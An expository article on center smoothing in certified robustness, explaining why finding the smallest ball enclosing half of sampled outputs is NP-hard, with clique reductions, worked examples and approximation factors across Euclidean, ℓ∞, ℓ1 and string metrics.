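# Approximate minimum enclosing balls in certified robustness: why the exact ball is hard to compute and what approximation costs

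## What is being certified, and why does a smallest ball appear?

The minimum enclosing ball of a set of points is the ball of smallest radius that contains all of them. In the plane, it is the smallest circle around the points. A variant has to contain only a fixed number of the points, such as half. Since 2021, such balls have been used in certified robustness, the part of machine learning that tries to prove that small changes to a model's input cannot change its output by much. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the outputs. Finding the smallest such ball is intractable for some important distances, so the method accepts a ball whose radius may be up to β times the minimum, and β appears in the guarantee.

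### Bounded change instead of an unchanged class

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the usual case, in which a network classifies an image correctly but misclassifies it after an attacker makes a change too slight for the human eye to see. Researchers have proposed many heuristic defences, but stronger attacks have since broken most of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction.

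The size of a perturbation here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixels. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, the whole range, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

Attacks work on models with richer outputs too. Kumar and Goldstein list speech recognisers that an attacker can make transcribe any phrase, reconstruction networks that lose a tumour from an MRI scan, and face detectors that miss the face. A proof that the output stays the same suits a classifier, which picks one of finitely many labels, but it is no use for these models. A face detector returns the coordinates of a box, and slight noise in the photograph may move the box's left edge from 112.0 to 112.3 pixels. If the output must not change at all, the detector fails on nearly every photograph because of shifts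 too small to matter. Rounding the coordinates to a coarse grid does not help much, since slight noise will still move a box near a grid line from one cell to the next. Captions have the same problem, because "a dog on the grass" and "a dog on grass" are different strings with the same meaning.

What matters is how far the output moves. Write f for the base model, f̄ for the version of it that carries the guarantee, and d for the distance by which two outputs are compared. For an input x and a perturbation size ε1, the goal is a number ε2 such that

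for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε1: d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ ε2.

The user chooses ε1, and the certification procedure computes a separate ε2 for each input. Because the procedure uses random samples, the statement holds with high probability (99% in Kumar and Goldstein's experiments).

This guarantee covers stability but not correctness. A model that returns the same box for every photograph satisfies it with ε2 = 0. A small ε2 is therefore useful only if the outputs of f̄ also stay close to those of f. Kumar and Goldstein measure that gap separately and call it smoothing error.

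### Distances and balls

The distance d is normally a metric, which means it is never negative, is zero only between identical outputs, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). Going from a to c through b is therefore never shorter than going directly.

The usual distance between boxes is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus intersection over union. If A is a square box with sides of 10 pixels and B is the same box shifted one pixel to the right, they share an area of 9 × 10 = 90 and together cover 100 + 100 − 90 = 110. Their intersection over union is 90/110, about 0.82, so their distance is about 0.18. Shifting the box another pixel gives C, which shares an area of 80 with A and together with A covers 120, so the distance between A and C is 1/3. The triangle inequality holds here because the distances from A to B and from B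 to C add up to about 0.36, slightly more than 1/3. Boxes that do not overlap have distance 1, the largest possible, so an ε2 of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

A ball of radius r around an output z is the set of all outputs within distance r of z. It need not be round if the distance isn't the ordinary straight-line one. Under the Jaccard distance, the ball of radius 0.2 around A is the set of all regions whose intersection with A is at least 80% of their union with A. This ball contains B but not C.

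Some useful distances are not metrics. To compute the total variation distance between two images, we subtract one from the other pixel by pixel and add up how much neighbouring pixels of the result differ. The one-row images (3, 5, 4) and (13, 15, 14) differ by 10 at every pixel, so the distance between them is zero even though the images are different. A distance that can be zero for different points but is otherwise a metric is called a pseudometric. Kumar and Goldstein point out that their proofs use only symmetry and the triangle inequality, so they also hold for pseudometrics.

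### What Gaussian noise guarantees

The method gets its robustness from randomized smoothing. Others introduced this technique for classifiers, and Cohen and colleagues later proved a tight robustness guarantee for it. Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of x, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the most common class. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against, and in a sense drowns them out.

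The guarantee rests on one inequality. Take any event that depends on the noisy input, for instance "the model answers *cat*", and suppose it has probability p when the noise is centred on x. If an attacker moves the centre to x′, at distance at most ε1, the event still has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε1/σ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

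The bound comes from the event of probability p that loses the most probability when the centre of the noise moves from x to x′. Cohen and colleagues show, with an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics, that this event is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of the move. For the half-space to have probability p, its boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, measured in the direction of x′. Moving the centre by ε1 brings it ε1/σ standard deviations nearer to the boundary, or carries it across, so the new probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε1/σ). No better bound is possible from p alone, because a model that splits its inputs along this half-space attains this one.

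Suppose p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε1 = 0.25. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, subtracting ε1/σ = 0.5 leaves 0.78, and Φ(0.78) = 0.78. So if the model gives an answer on 90% of noisy copies of x, it gives the same answer on at least 78% of noisy copies of x′. Doubling ε1 to 0.5 lowers the guarantee to 61%. The guarantee falls to 50% at ε1 = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64, and up to that distance the majority answer cannot change.

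The argument does not depend on the model's internals, so the model can be a network of any size and architecture. This is why smoothing worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when Cohen and colleagues knew of no other certified defence that did. Their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet against perturbations of length below 0.5.

### From a majority vote to the centre of a ball

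A vote needs voters who agree. Noisy copies of a photograph of a cat will mostly produce the identical label, but ten thousand noisy copies of a portrait may produce ten thousand slightly different boxes, each with a single vote. Kumar and Goldstein replace agreement by closeness. Their smoothed model looks for the smallest ball, anywhere in the output space, that catches at least half of the outputs, and returns its centre:

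f̄(x) = the z for which r is smallest, subject to P[f(X) ∈ B(z, r)] ≥ 1/2,

where X is x plus Gaussian noise and B(z, r) is the ball of radius r around z. If several balls tie, any of their centres will do.

The output of f either lands in a given ball or does not, so the Gaussian bound applies to this event as it did to "the model answers *cat*". With ε1/σ = 0.5 as before, a ball around f̄(x) that contains more than 69.2% of the outputs at x still contains more than half at every x′ the attacker can reach. Let R be the radius of such a ball. The smallest ball containing half of the outputs at x′ then has radius at most R. These two balls must overlap, because one contains half of the outputs at x′ and the other contains more than half, so their centres are no further apart than the sum of their radii. The threshold is one half to guarantee this overlap, and the ball is the smallest one to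 keep the sum of radii small. The centre therefore moves by at most 2R with exact balls, and by at most (1+β)R when the balls may have up to β times the smallest radius.

Averaging is a more familiar way to combine many outputs into one. Suppose the left edge of a box comes out at 9, 10, 11, 14 and 16 pixels on five noisy copies. The mean is 12. On a line, a ball is an interval, so the smallest ball containing at least half of the five points is the shortest interval containing three of them. That interval runs from 9 to 11, with centre 10 and radius 1; the next shortest, from 10 to 14, has radius 2. If the last copy returns 1016 instead of 16, the mean jumps to 212, but the shortest interval is still 9 to 11 and its centre is still 10.

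The resistance has a limit, and the limit is again one half. As long as 9, 10 and 11 stay put, the other two points can go anywhere and the centre will lie between 8 and 12, because the winning interval has radius at most 1 and must include at least one of the three. An attacker who controls three points can stack them at 1000 and take the centre there. (In one dimension the median would resist outliers as well. It requires putting the outputs in order, though, and images or captions have no natural order.)

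The definition also does not make every output stable. In a photograph with two faces, a detector might box the left face on 55% of noisy copies and the right face on 45%. The smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs is then centred on the left face. With ε1/σ = 0.5, the Gaussian bound guarantees the left face only 35% of the outputs at x′, so a perturbation may well change the majority and move the centre to the right face. R must then cover the distance between the two faces. If their boxes do not overlap, that is a Jaccard distance of 1, the maximum, and the certificate is empty. This seems the right outcome, because the base model was split almost evenly between the faces.

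### Names for the problem, and some complexity terms

In practice, we have only n samples of the output distribution, so the task is to find the smallest ball that contains at least half of n given points. This task has several names. Shenmaier (2013), in *The smallest k-enclosing ball problem*, studies the version where the ball must contain at least k of the n points, and center smoothing needs k = n/2. Cavaleiro and Alizadeh (2017), in *A branch-and-bound algorithm for the minimum radius k-enclosing ball problem*, also list it as "1-center with outliers", from which center smoothing takes its name. The meaning of k varies between papers. In *k-Center Clustering with Outliers in the Sliding-Window Model* (2021), for example, k is the number of balls and z is the number of points that may be left out, so center smoothing has k = 1 and z = n/2. *A Sub-linear Time Framework for Geometric Optimization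 with Outliers in High Dimensions* (2020) uses the term "minimum enclosing ball with outliers" and assumes that the share of outliers is small. Algorithms designed for that case may not work for center smoothing, which can leave out half of the points.

Leaving points out is what makes the task hard. If the ball must contain all n points in Euclidean space, Cavaleiro and Alizadeh note, the problem is a quadratic program that standard methods solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. With k = n/2 one must also decide which half to enclose. Five points offer ten triples. Ten thousand points, Kumar and Goldstein's default sample, offer more than 10^3000 halves. A large number of candidates proves nothing by itself, since there are also enormously many routes between two towns and finding the shortest is easy. For a real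 proof of difficulty one needs a few terms from complexity theory:

- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.
- For optimization problems, course notes from MIT (2006) put it this way: the problem is NP-hard if a black box that solves it would let one solve an NP-hard yes-or-no problem in polynomial time.
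- A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also lies in NP. Strictly, the term fits only the yes-or-no version, "is there a ball of radius at most r that contains half of the points?", although Kumar and Goldstein use it for the search for the ball as well.
- An algorithm has approximation factor β if, on every input, its ball contains the required number of points and has a radius at most β times the smallest possible. Exact algorithms have β = 1. The factor describes the worst case, and on a particular input the ball may be much better.
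- A polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, reaches factor 1+ε for any fixed ε > 0 in time polynomial in the input. The power may grow as ε shrinks: a running time of n^(1/ε) qualifies, and at ε = 0.1 it is already n^10.
- A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS, must be polynomial in 1/ε too, which rules out n^(1/ε).

Earlier smoothed classifiers counted votes, which involves no optimization, so they needed no approximation factor β. Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein presented at NeurIPS in 2021, introduced the problem of finding a smallest ball. Shenmaier had already proved that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard in Euclidean space when the dimension is part of the input, so an approximation was needed.

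## Why is the exact ball NP-hard to find in high-dimensional Euclidean space?

The smallest k-enclosing ball problem is strongly NP-hard for points in Euclidean space when the dimension is part of the input. Shenmaier (2013) proved this in a conference paper, *Complexity and approximation of the smallest k-enclosing ball problem*, settling an open question. Kumar and Goldstein, who cite Shenmaier's 2015 paper of the same title, call the search for the smallest half-enclosing ball "an NP-complete problem for a general metric", and later write that it is NP-complete for certain metrics. A reader could wrongly take this to mean that the problem is hard only for unusual distances.

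Hardness for Euclidean distance is a stronger result than hardness for a general metric. An algorithm that worked for every metric would also work for the Euclidean one, so Euclidean hardness implies general hardness. The converse does not hold, because the hard cases might all involve distances that never occur in Euclidean space.

Kumar and Goldstein's wording may still be accurate, since the 2015 article probably covers other distances too. A catalogue record lists "(2−ε)-inapproximability" among the article's keywords, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor below two. That result can't apply to Euclidean distance unless P = NP, because Shenmaier also gave a PTAS for that case.

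### Two easy versions of the problem

Suppose the ball must contain all n points p₁, …, pₙ. A ball with centre z then needs a radius equal to the largest of the distances ‖z − pᵢ‖. This largest distance is a convex function of z, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, and an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

The problem also has a convenient algebraic form. Expanding the square gives ‖z − pᵢ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2pᵢ·z + ‖pᵢ‖². The term ‖z‖² is the same for all points and the rest is linear in z, so the task is to

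minimise ‖z‖² + t, subject to t ≥ ‖pᵢ‖² − 2pᵢ·z for every i.

This is a quadratic program with one linear constraint per point, and is tractable even when z has hundreds of thousands of coordinates. *Towards the Methodology for Solving the Minimum Enclosing Ball and Related Problems* (Vrahatis, 2024) credits Megiddo with a 1982 method that takes time linear in the number of points when the dimension is fixed.

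If the ball has to contain only k of the points, the radius needed at centre z is the k-th smallest distance instead of the largest, and it is no longer a convex function of z. Take the points 0, 1, 10 and 12 on a line, with k = 2. The radius has three local minima: 0.5 at z = 0.5, 4.5 at z = 5.5 and 1 at z = 11. A downhill search that starts at 7 ends at 11, with twice the smallest radius. On a line we can sort the points and compare neighbours, but in high dimensions there may be too many local minima to compare. If n points all lie at the same distance from one another, every choice of k of them has its own local minimum.

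In a fixed dimension d, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The smallest ball around any set of points is also the smallest ball around at most d+1 of them, all on its surface. In the plane, two or three points are enough. An algorithm can therefore go through all sets of at most d+1 points, compute the smallest ball around each set, count how many points it contains, and keep the smallest ball that contains at least k. For 10,000 points in the plane, this means checking about 1.7 × 10¹¹ triples, which is slow. Faster exact methods exist. Cavaleiro and Alizadeh trace the early ones to Aggarwal and colleagues, who searched diagrams that divide the plane into regions according to which k points are nearest.

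The number of sets to try grows roughly as n^(d+1), which is exponential in the dimension d. This makes the method useless for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 coordinates. Since n points always fit into a flat space of at most n−1 dimensions, we could first reduce d to n−1, but we would then have to try every subset of the points.

### From cliques to balls

Shenmaier's proof shows that a fast algorithm for the smallest k-enclosing ball would also solve the k-clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains k vertices with an edge between every two. This problem is NP-complete when k is part of the input.

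The reduction starts from an s-regular graph, in which every vertex has exactly s edges. This restriction does not make the clique problem easier. Bandyapadhyay, Lochet and Saurabh (2023), in *FPT Constant-Approximations for Capacitated Clustering to Minimize the Sum of Cluster Radii*, who adapt Shenmaier's reduction to a different clustering problem, cite a lemma by Brandes and colleagues for this step. A simple construction also works:

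1. Let s be the largest number of edges at any vertex, and make s copies of the graph.
2. For each vertex that has only t < s edges, add s−t new vertices, and connect each of them to all s copies of that vertex.

Now every vertex has s edges. No triangle contains a new edge, because no edge joins two copies of the same vertex or two new vertices. So for k ≥ 3, the new graph has a k-clique exactly when the old one does.

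The next step is to represent the n vertices of the regular graph as points in m-dimensional space, where m is the number of edges. The i-th coordinate of a vertex's point is 1 if edge i ends at that vertex and 0 otherwise, so every point has exactly s coordinates equal to 1. Two adjacent vertices have one edge in common, so their points both equal 1 in one coordinate and differ in 2(s−1) others. Each difference adds 1 to the squared distance, which is therefore 2(s−1). The points of two non-adjacent vertices are never both 1 in the same coordinate, so their squared distance is 2s. Points of adjacent vertices are thus slightly closer together than those of non-adjacent ones.

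A k-clique becomes k points at equal distances from one another. For k = 3 they form an equilateral triangle, for k = 4 a regular tetrahedron. The smallest ball around them is centred on their mean and has squared radius

A = (1 − 1/k)(s − 1).

If the graph has no k-clique, the smallest ball must be larger. For any k of the points and any centre z, the largest squared distance from z is at least the average squared distance. That average is smallest when z is the mean of the k points, where it equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, divided by k². There are k(k−1)/2 pairs and each contributes at least 2(s−1) to the sum, so the average is at least A. Each pair without an edge contributes 2 more, which adds 2/k² to the average. Without a k-clique, any k vertices include at least one such pair, so the squared radius r² of the smallest ball is at least A + 2/k². Bandyapadhyay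 and colleagues quote Shenmaier's lemma with the slightly weaker bound A + 1/k², which is enough for the proof.

An algorithm that finds the smallest k-enclosing ball would therefore let us decide the clique problem by building the points in polynomial time, computing r² and comparing it with A. The points need many dimensions because a k-clique requires k points at equal distances from one another, which is possible only in k−1 or more dimensions. The plane, for example, allows at most three such points.

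### A worked example with six vertices

The triangular prism has two triangles, with an edge joining each corner of one to the matching corner of the other. The graph K₃,₃ has two groups of three vertices, with an edge joining every vertex in one group to every vertex in the other and no edges inside the groups. Both graphs are 3-regular with six vertices and nine edges, so each becomes six points in nine-dimensional space, and each point has three coordinates equal to 1. Only the prism contains triangles. For s = 3 and k = 3, A is (2/3) × 2 = 4/3.

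If we number the edges of one triangle in the prism first and the connecting edges last, the corners of that triangle become

(1,0,1,0,0,0,1,0,0), (1,1,0,0,0,0,0,1,0) and (0,1,1,0,0,0,0,0,1).

Any two of these corners differ in four coordinates. The mean of all the corners is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and its squared distance to each corner is 12/9 = 4/3, which matches the formula.

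Each graph offers 20 ways to choose three vertices. The size of the smallest ball depends only on how many edges lie among the three:

| Edges among the three vertices | Squared side lengths of the triangle | Squared radius of the ball | Number of triples in the prism | Number of triples in K₃,₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 6 | 1.60 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 | 4, 6, 6 | 1.80 | 6 | 0 |
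| 0 | 6, 6, 6 | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |

The smallest ball containing three points thus has r² = 4/3 for the prism and r² = 1.6 for K₃,₃. For triangle-free graphs, r² is at least A + 2/k², which is about 1.56 here, so the value for K₃,₃ is slightly above the bound.

Checking twenty triples is easy, and for any fixed k an algorithm can try all sets of k vertices in polynomial time. The problem becomes hard when k grows with the graph. A graph with 1,000 vertices has more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20 vertices.

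### Exactly half of the points

In center smoothing, the ball must contain half of the points, so k is fixed. Hardness for arbitrary k does not settle this case, because all the hard inputs might have a k far from half the number of points. Adding extra points to the construction shows that the problem remains hard when k is half the number of points. The derivation below uses direct calculation, not a published theorem.

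The reduction starts with the n points of an s-regular graph and a clique size k with 4 ≤ k < n. It adds n−k+1 copies of the origin and k+1 copies of a point at distance 10s from the origin. Repeated points are allowed because a model can return the same output for several noisy copies of an input. If the points had to be distinct, we could move the copies apart by much less than the gap between the two cases. The total is n + (n−k+1) + (k+1) = 2n+2 points, and the ball must contain n+1 of them.

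A small ball cannot contain any of the distant points. There are only k+1 of them, fewer than the n+1 points the ball must contain, so a ball that contains one must also contain the origin or a vertex point. Vertex points lie at distance √s from the origin, so such a ball has a radius of at least 4.5s, far above the relevant radii, which are close to √s or less. The n+1 points in a small ball must therefore be vertices or copies of the origin. At most n−k+1 of them are copies of the origin, so at least k are vertices. If the graph has no k-clique, the earlier bound r² ≥ A + 2/k² still applies.

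If the graph does have a k-clique, the ball around it has to contain the origin as well, or the copies would be of no use. Let c be the centre of that ball, the mean of the k clique points. The clique has k(k−1)/2 edges inside it, and c has the value 2/k in each of those coordinates, because two of the k points have a one there. Another k(s−k+1) edges lead out of the clique, and in those coordinates c has the value 1/k. All its other coordinates are zero. The squared distance from c to the origin is therefore

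‖c‖² = (k(k−1)/2)(4/k²) + k(s−k+1)/k² = (k+s−1)/k.

The origin lies in the ball if this is at most A = (k−1)(s−1)/k. Multiplying by k and rearranging turns the condition into

(s−2)(k−2) ≥ 2.

Each member of a k-clique has at least k−1 edges, so s is at least k−1. When k ≥ 4, s−2 is at least 1 and k−2 is at least 2, so the condition holds. The ball around the clique contains k vertices and n−k+1 copies of the origin, n+1 points in all. The smallest half-enclosing ball therefore has r² ≤ A exactly when the graph has a k-clique, so finding that ball is NP-hard.

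For k = 3 the condition can fail. In the prism, (s−2)(k−2) is 1, and the origin lies outside the ball, at squared distance 5/3 from the centre when the squared radius is 4/3. This does not weaken the proof, since triangles are easy to find. In the graph of the octahedron, which has six vertices with four edges each, the condition just holds for k = 3. Adding four copies of the origin and four distant points brings the total to 14 points. The ball around a triangle then has r² = 2, passes exactly through the origin and contains 3 + 4 = 7 points.

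The distant points are not essential. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues point out that one can assume k ≤ n/2, because joining two copies of a graph by a path of three edges doubles the number of vertices without creating a larger clique. Adding n−2k copies of the origin then gives 2n−2k points, and a ball that contains half of them, or n−k points, again includes at least k vertices.

### What "NP-complete" and "strongly" add

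The yes-or-no version of the problem asks whether some ball with r² ≤ ρ contains at least k of the given points, for a given number ρ. It is in NP because an algorithm can check a proposed list of k points in polynomial time, by using the quadratic program to find the smallest ball around them and comparing its r² with ρ.

An algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question using exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors that could change the answer. If the points have rational coordinates, the centre of their smallest ball solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so the centre and the squared radius are also rational. The radius itself may be irrational, as √(4/3) is, which is why the question uses r². *The Smallest Enclosing Ball of Balls* (Fischer and Gärtner, 2004) derives the basic operations of an exact algorithm for the more general problem of enclosing a set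 of balls, and shows that rational arithmetic handles them efficiently. The yes-or-no version is therefore NP-complete.

Some NP-hard problems are hard only when the numbers in them are very large. For example, the knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of objects that stays within a weight limit. If all the weights are small whole numbers, a table with one column per possible weight solves it quickly. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it remains NP-hard when its numbers are no larger than a fixed power of the input's length. The clique reduction shows that finding the exact ball is strongly NP-hard, because all its coordinates are 0 or 1 except those of the distant points, which need no number larger than 10s.

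Strong hardness has a consequence for approximation. With a k-clique the squared radius is at most A, and without one it is at least A + 2/k². The ratio between these values is

1 + 2/(k(k−1)(s−1)),

which is more than 1 + 2/n³. Suppose there were an FPTAS. We could run it with ε = 1/(2n³). If the graph had a k-clique, the squared radius of the returned ball would be at most (1+ε)²A, which is still below A + 2/k², so the result would reveal whether the clique exists. The running time of an FPTAS is polynomial in 1/ε, which is only 2n³ here, so we would have a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. So there is no FPTAS unless P = NP. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues use the same kind of argument for their problem, in which two balls of limited capacity must cover all the points. They find a gap of order 1/n⁵, and it rules out an FPTAS there too.

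The argument does not rule out algorithms with a fixed factor above 1, because the gap between the two radii is tiny. For a graph with 1,000 vertices, s = 100 and k = 20, it guarantees only that the radii differ by a factor of about 1.00003. An algorithm with β = 1.01 could return balls of the same size in both cases and still meet its guarantee. Shenmaier's PTAS reaches every fixed factor above 1, so no reduction could widen the gap to a constant factor in Euclidean space unless P = NP. The theorem rules out β = 1 as a polynomial-time guarantee for all inputs, but it does not explain why β should be as large as 2.

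### Hard inputs and typical network outputs

NP-hardness is a worst-case property. The proof uses points that encode a graph, and it gives no reason to expect the outputs of a face detector or an image reconstruction network to resemble them.

Even for the points that encode a graph, the problem is hard only if the exact optimum is required. The squared distance between any two of these points is at most 2s. By Jung's theorem, which bounds the radius of the ball needed to enclose a set of given diameter, any k of them therefore fit into a ball with squared radius (1 − 1/k)s. The smallest possible squared radius for k points is at least (1 − 1/k)(s − 1), so any choice of k vertices gives a radius at most √(s/(s−1)) times the smallest. For s = 100, that factor is 1.005. With β = 1.005, the guarantee of center smoothing would be 2.005R instead of 2R, a negligible difference.

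Many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. *Minimum Enclosing Ball Revisited* (2019) discusses attempts to explain this by the stability of the input. For the ball that encloses all points, an input is stable if removing a small share of the points cannot shrink the radius much, for example if removing 1% of them never reduces it by 10%. This idea does not carry over directly to center smoothing, which leaves out up to half of the points. If 60% of a model's outputs lie close together and the rest are scattered far away, the input would be very unstable in this sense, but it may still be easy because even a crude search will find the right group.

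Cavaleiro and Alizadeh (2022), in *A branch-and-bound method for the minimum k-enclosing ball problem*, report that their method solves small and medium-sized data sets exactly in a short time. It adds points to a set one by one and computes the smallest ball around the set after each addition. Adding a point can never make this ball smaller, so once the ball is at least as large as the best solution found so far, the method can discard every larger set that contains the current one. In their earlier preprint, they put distant points in the parts of the search with the most branches, where the method can discard many sets at once. They search the other parts first because good solutions are more likely there. It is uncertain how far this scales, since a complete set has 5,000 points when there are 10,000 samples, and the number of sets still grows exponentially in the worst case.

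Cavaleiro and Alizadeh also give a lower bound on the smallest radius, which we can use to judge a particular ball without finding the smallest one. The k points in the smallest ball form k(k−1)/2 pairs, and no pair is further apart than the ball's diameter. The diameter is therefore at least the k(k−1)/2-th smallest distance among all pairs of points. For k = n/2, this is roughly the lower quartile of all pairwise distances. If exactly a quarter of the pairs are less than 0.30 apart, no ball enclosing half the points can have a radius much below 0.15. A ball of radius 0.18 would then be at most about 1.2 times the smallest, whatever the algorithm's worst-case factor. The argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it also works for the Jaccard distance.

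However, a good result on one set of samples does not justify a smaller β in the certificate. In Kumar and Goldstein's proof, β applies to the ball at the perturbed input x′, not the clean input x. The user can examine the outputs at x, but the attacker chooses x′, and the certificate has to cover every x′ within distance ε1. Unless someone proves that the outputs at all these inputs are easy cases, β has to hold in the worst case.

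## How does the difficulty depend on the output metric?

Depending on the output metric, finding the smallest ball that encloses half of the points can be as easy as sorting, or so hard that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. The difficulty depends largely on which points may serve as the centre. A detector's box has only four coordinates, whereas the number of possible captions grows exponentially with their length. The difficulty also depends on whether enclosing all the points is already hard. In Euclidean space that is easy, and the only difficulty is choosing which half to enclose. For strings, sets and rankings, enclosing all the points is itself NP-hard.

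### Short lists, numbers and boxes

The problem is easiest when the permitted centres form a short, explicit list. For each centre, an algorithm can compute the distance to every sample and find the smallest radius that contains half of them. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and 10,000 samples, this takes ten million distance lookups.

Kumar and Goldstein say that their algorithm finds the exact radius for graph distances and for small discrete sets of outputs. However, it tries only sampled outputs as centres, so it can miss the best centre. Suppose a model returns four neighbours of a hub node equally often, but never the hub, and these neighbours have no edges between them. They are two steps apart, so a ball centred on one of them needs radius 2 to contain half of the outputs, while a ball centred on the hub needs only radius 1. To find the exact radius in such cases, the algorithm must also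 try nodes that never occur in the sample.

The list must also be the same for every input, because the robustness proof treats the clean output f̄(x) as a possible centre at x′, and f̄(x) may not be among the samples drawn there. With a fixed list, f̄(x) is always a candidate at x′, so trying every centre gives β = 1 and a guarantee of 2R. The base model's outputs need not be on the list, but R may grow if the list has no centre close to them.

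The simplest example is class labels, with a distance of 0 between equal labels and 1 between different ones. If some label has at least half of the votes, the smallest ball containing half of them has radius 0 and is centred on that label. If the votes split 40, 30 and 30, the smallest ball has radius 1 and any label can be its centre. Center smoothing therefore doesn't single out the label with 40 votes, whereas an ordinary vote would.

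For real numbers there are infinitely many possible centres, but only a few of them matter. The shortest interval containing half of the samples contains consecutive ones, so it is enough to sort the samples and slide a window over them. Take the eight numbers

12, 14, 17, 19, 31, 33, 36, 40.

A window of four has five possible positions, with lengths 7, 17, 16, 17 and 9. The first is the shortest, so the centre is 15.5 and the radius 3.5. The other 65 of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight numbers skip a number in between and cannot do better. The mean, 25.25, and the median, 25, both fall in the gap between the two groups, where the model never gave an answer. Sorting takes most of the time, so the computation is still fast with ten thousand samples.

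Boxes are harder, but the search is still low-dimensional because four numbers determine a box. Whether a box C lies within Jaccard distance r of a sampled box depends on a few polynomial inequalities in those four numbers. For n samples, the boundaries of these inequalities divide the space of possible centres into at most order n⁴ regions, and all centres in a region are within r of the same samples. An algorithm can therefore test one centre per region and then adjust r. This finds an exact ball in polynomial time in principle, but for 10,000 samples n⁴ is 10¹⁶. It may be quicker to restrict the centre to boxes with whole-pixel corners. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 1.1 billion of these, so comparing each with 10,000 samples still takes about 10¹³ distance computations per image.

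### Vectors: enclosing all points is easy, enclosing half is not

Under any norm, the largest distance from a centre to the points is a convex function of the centre. For the common norms, this convexity leads to simple algorithms for finding a ball that encloses all the points.

The ℓ∞ distance between two vectors is their largest difference in any coordinate. The best centre lies halfway between the smallest and largest values in each coordinate, and the radius is half the widest range. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates. Finding the smallest ball is then a linear programme, with one variable for each coordinate of the centre, one for each absolute difference, and one constraint per point requiring its differences to add up to at most the radius r. Total variation works the same way, with differences between neighbouring pixels.

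The smallest ball need not be unique under these norms. Vrahatis (2024), in *Towards the Mathematical Foundation of the Minimum Enclosing Ball and Related Problems*, lists spaces where it is unique, including Euclidean space. The paper contrasts them with strings under Hamming distance, where the smallest ball may not be unique and is NP-hard to find. But having several solutions does not by itself make the problem hard. Under ℓ∞, for example, every point (1, y) with y between −1 and 1 is the centre of a smallest ball enclosing (0, 0) and (2, 0), and finding one is trivial.

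Finding the smallest ball that encloses half of the points is NP-hard under ℓ∞, by a short reduction from the clique problem. Each vertex of a graph becomes a point with one coordinate for every pair of vertices not joined by an edge. In that coordinate, one vertex of the pair has the value 1, the other has −1, and all the rest have 0. The points of a k-clique never include both 1 and −1 in the same coordinate, so a ball of radius ½ contains them. Any k vertices that do not form a clique include a pair without an edge, whose points are 2 apart, so the ball needs a radius of at least 1.

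We can add n−2k copies of the origin, as in the Euclidean case, to make this a question about exactly half of the points. The ball around a clique also contains the origin, because each coordinate of the ball's centre is 0, ½ or −½.

The radii in the two cases differ by a factor of two, whereas in the Euclidean proof they differed only slightly. A polynomial-time algorithm with any factor below 2 could therefore distinguish the two cases and decide the clique problem. Unless P = NP, β = 2 is the best possible guarantee for ℓ∞ and for any method that must work with every metric. The keyword "(2−ε)-inapproximability" in Shenmaier's 2015 article may refer to this kind of result.

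For ℓ1, we can reuse the points from the Euclidean proof, which have one coordinate per edge. Let K = k(k−1)/2, the number of edges in a k-clique. Add n−k+1 copies of an all-ones point and k+1 copies of a distant point, so that a small ball with half of the 2n+2 points must contain the all-ones point and at least k vertices. The ball can reach the all-ones point only if the coordinates of its centre add up to at least K. Raising a coordinate brings the centre closer to the two endpoints of that edge and takes it further from every other vertex. It is therefore best to raise the coordinates of edges that join two of the k chosen vertices. No coordinate should exceed 1, so the whole amount K fits on such edges only if there are K of them, which makes the k vertices a clique. (The distances to the all-ones point and to the vertices must be equal in the clique case. An extra coordinate for the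 all-ones point, or one for each vertex, takes care of this.)

Hardness for total variation follows from hardness for ℓ1, because the total variation distance between two single-row images is the ℓ1 distance between their lists of neighbouring-pixel differences, and every such list comes from some image. The arguments for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are direct calculations, not taken from published theorems.

### Strings of equal length

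The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. For binary strings it equals the ℓ1 distance, but the centre must also be a binary string. This restriction makes even the full problem hard. For the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, the fractional centre (½, ½) has distance 1 to all four, but any binary centre has distance 2 to one of them.

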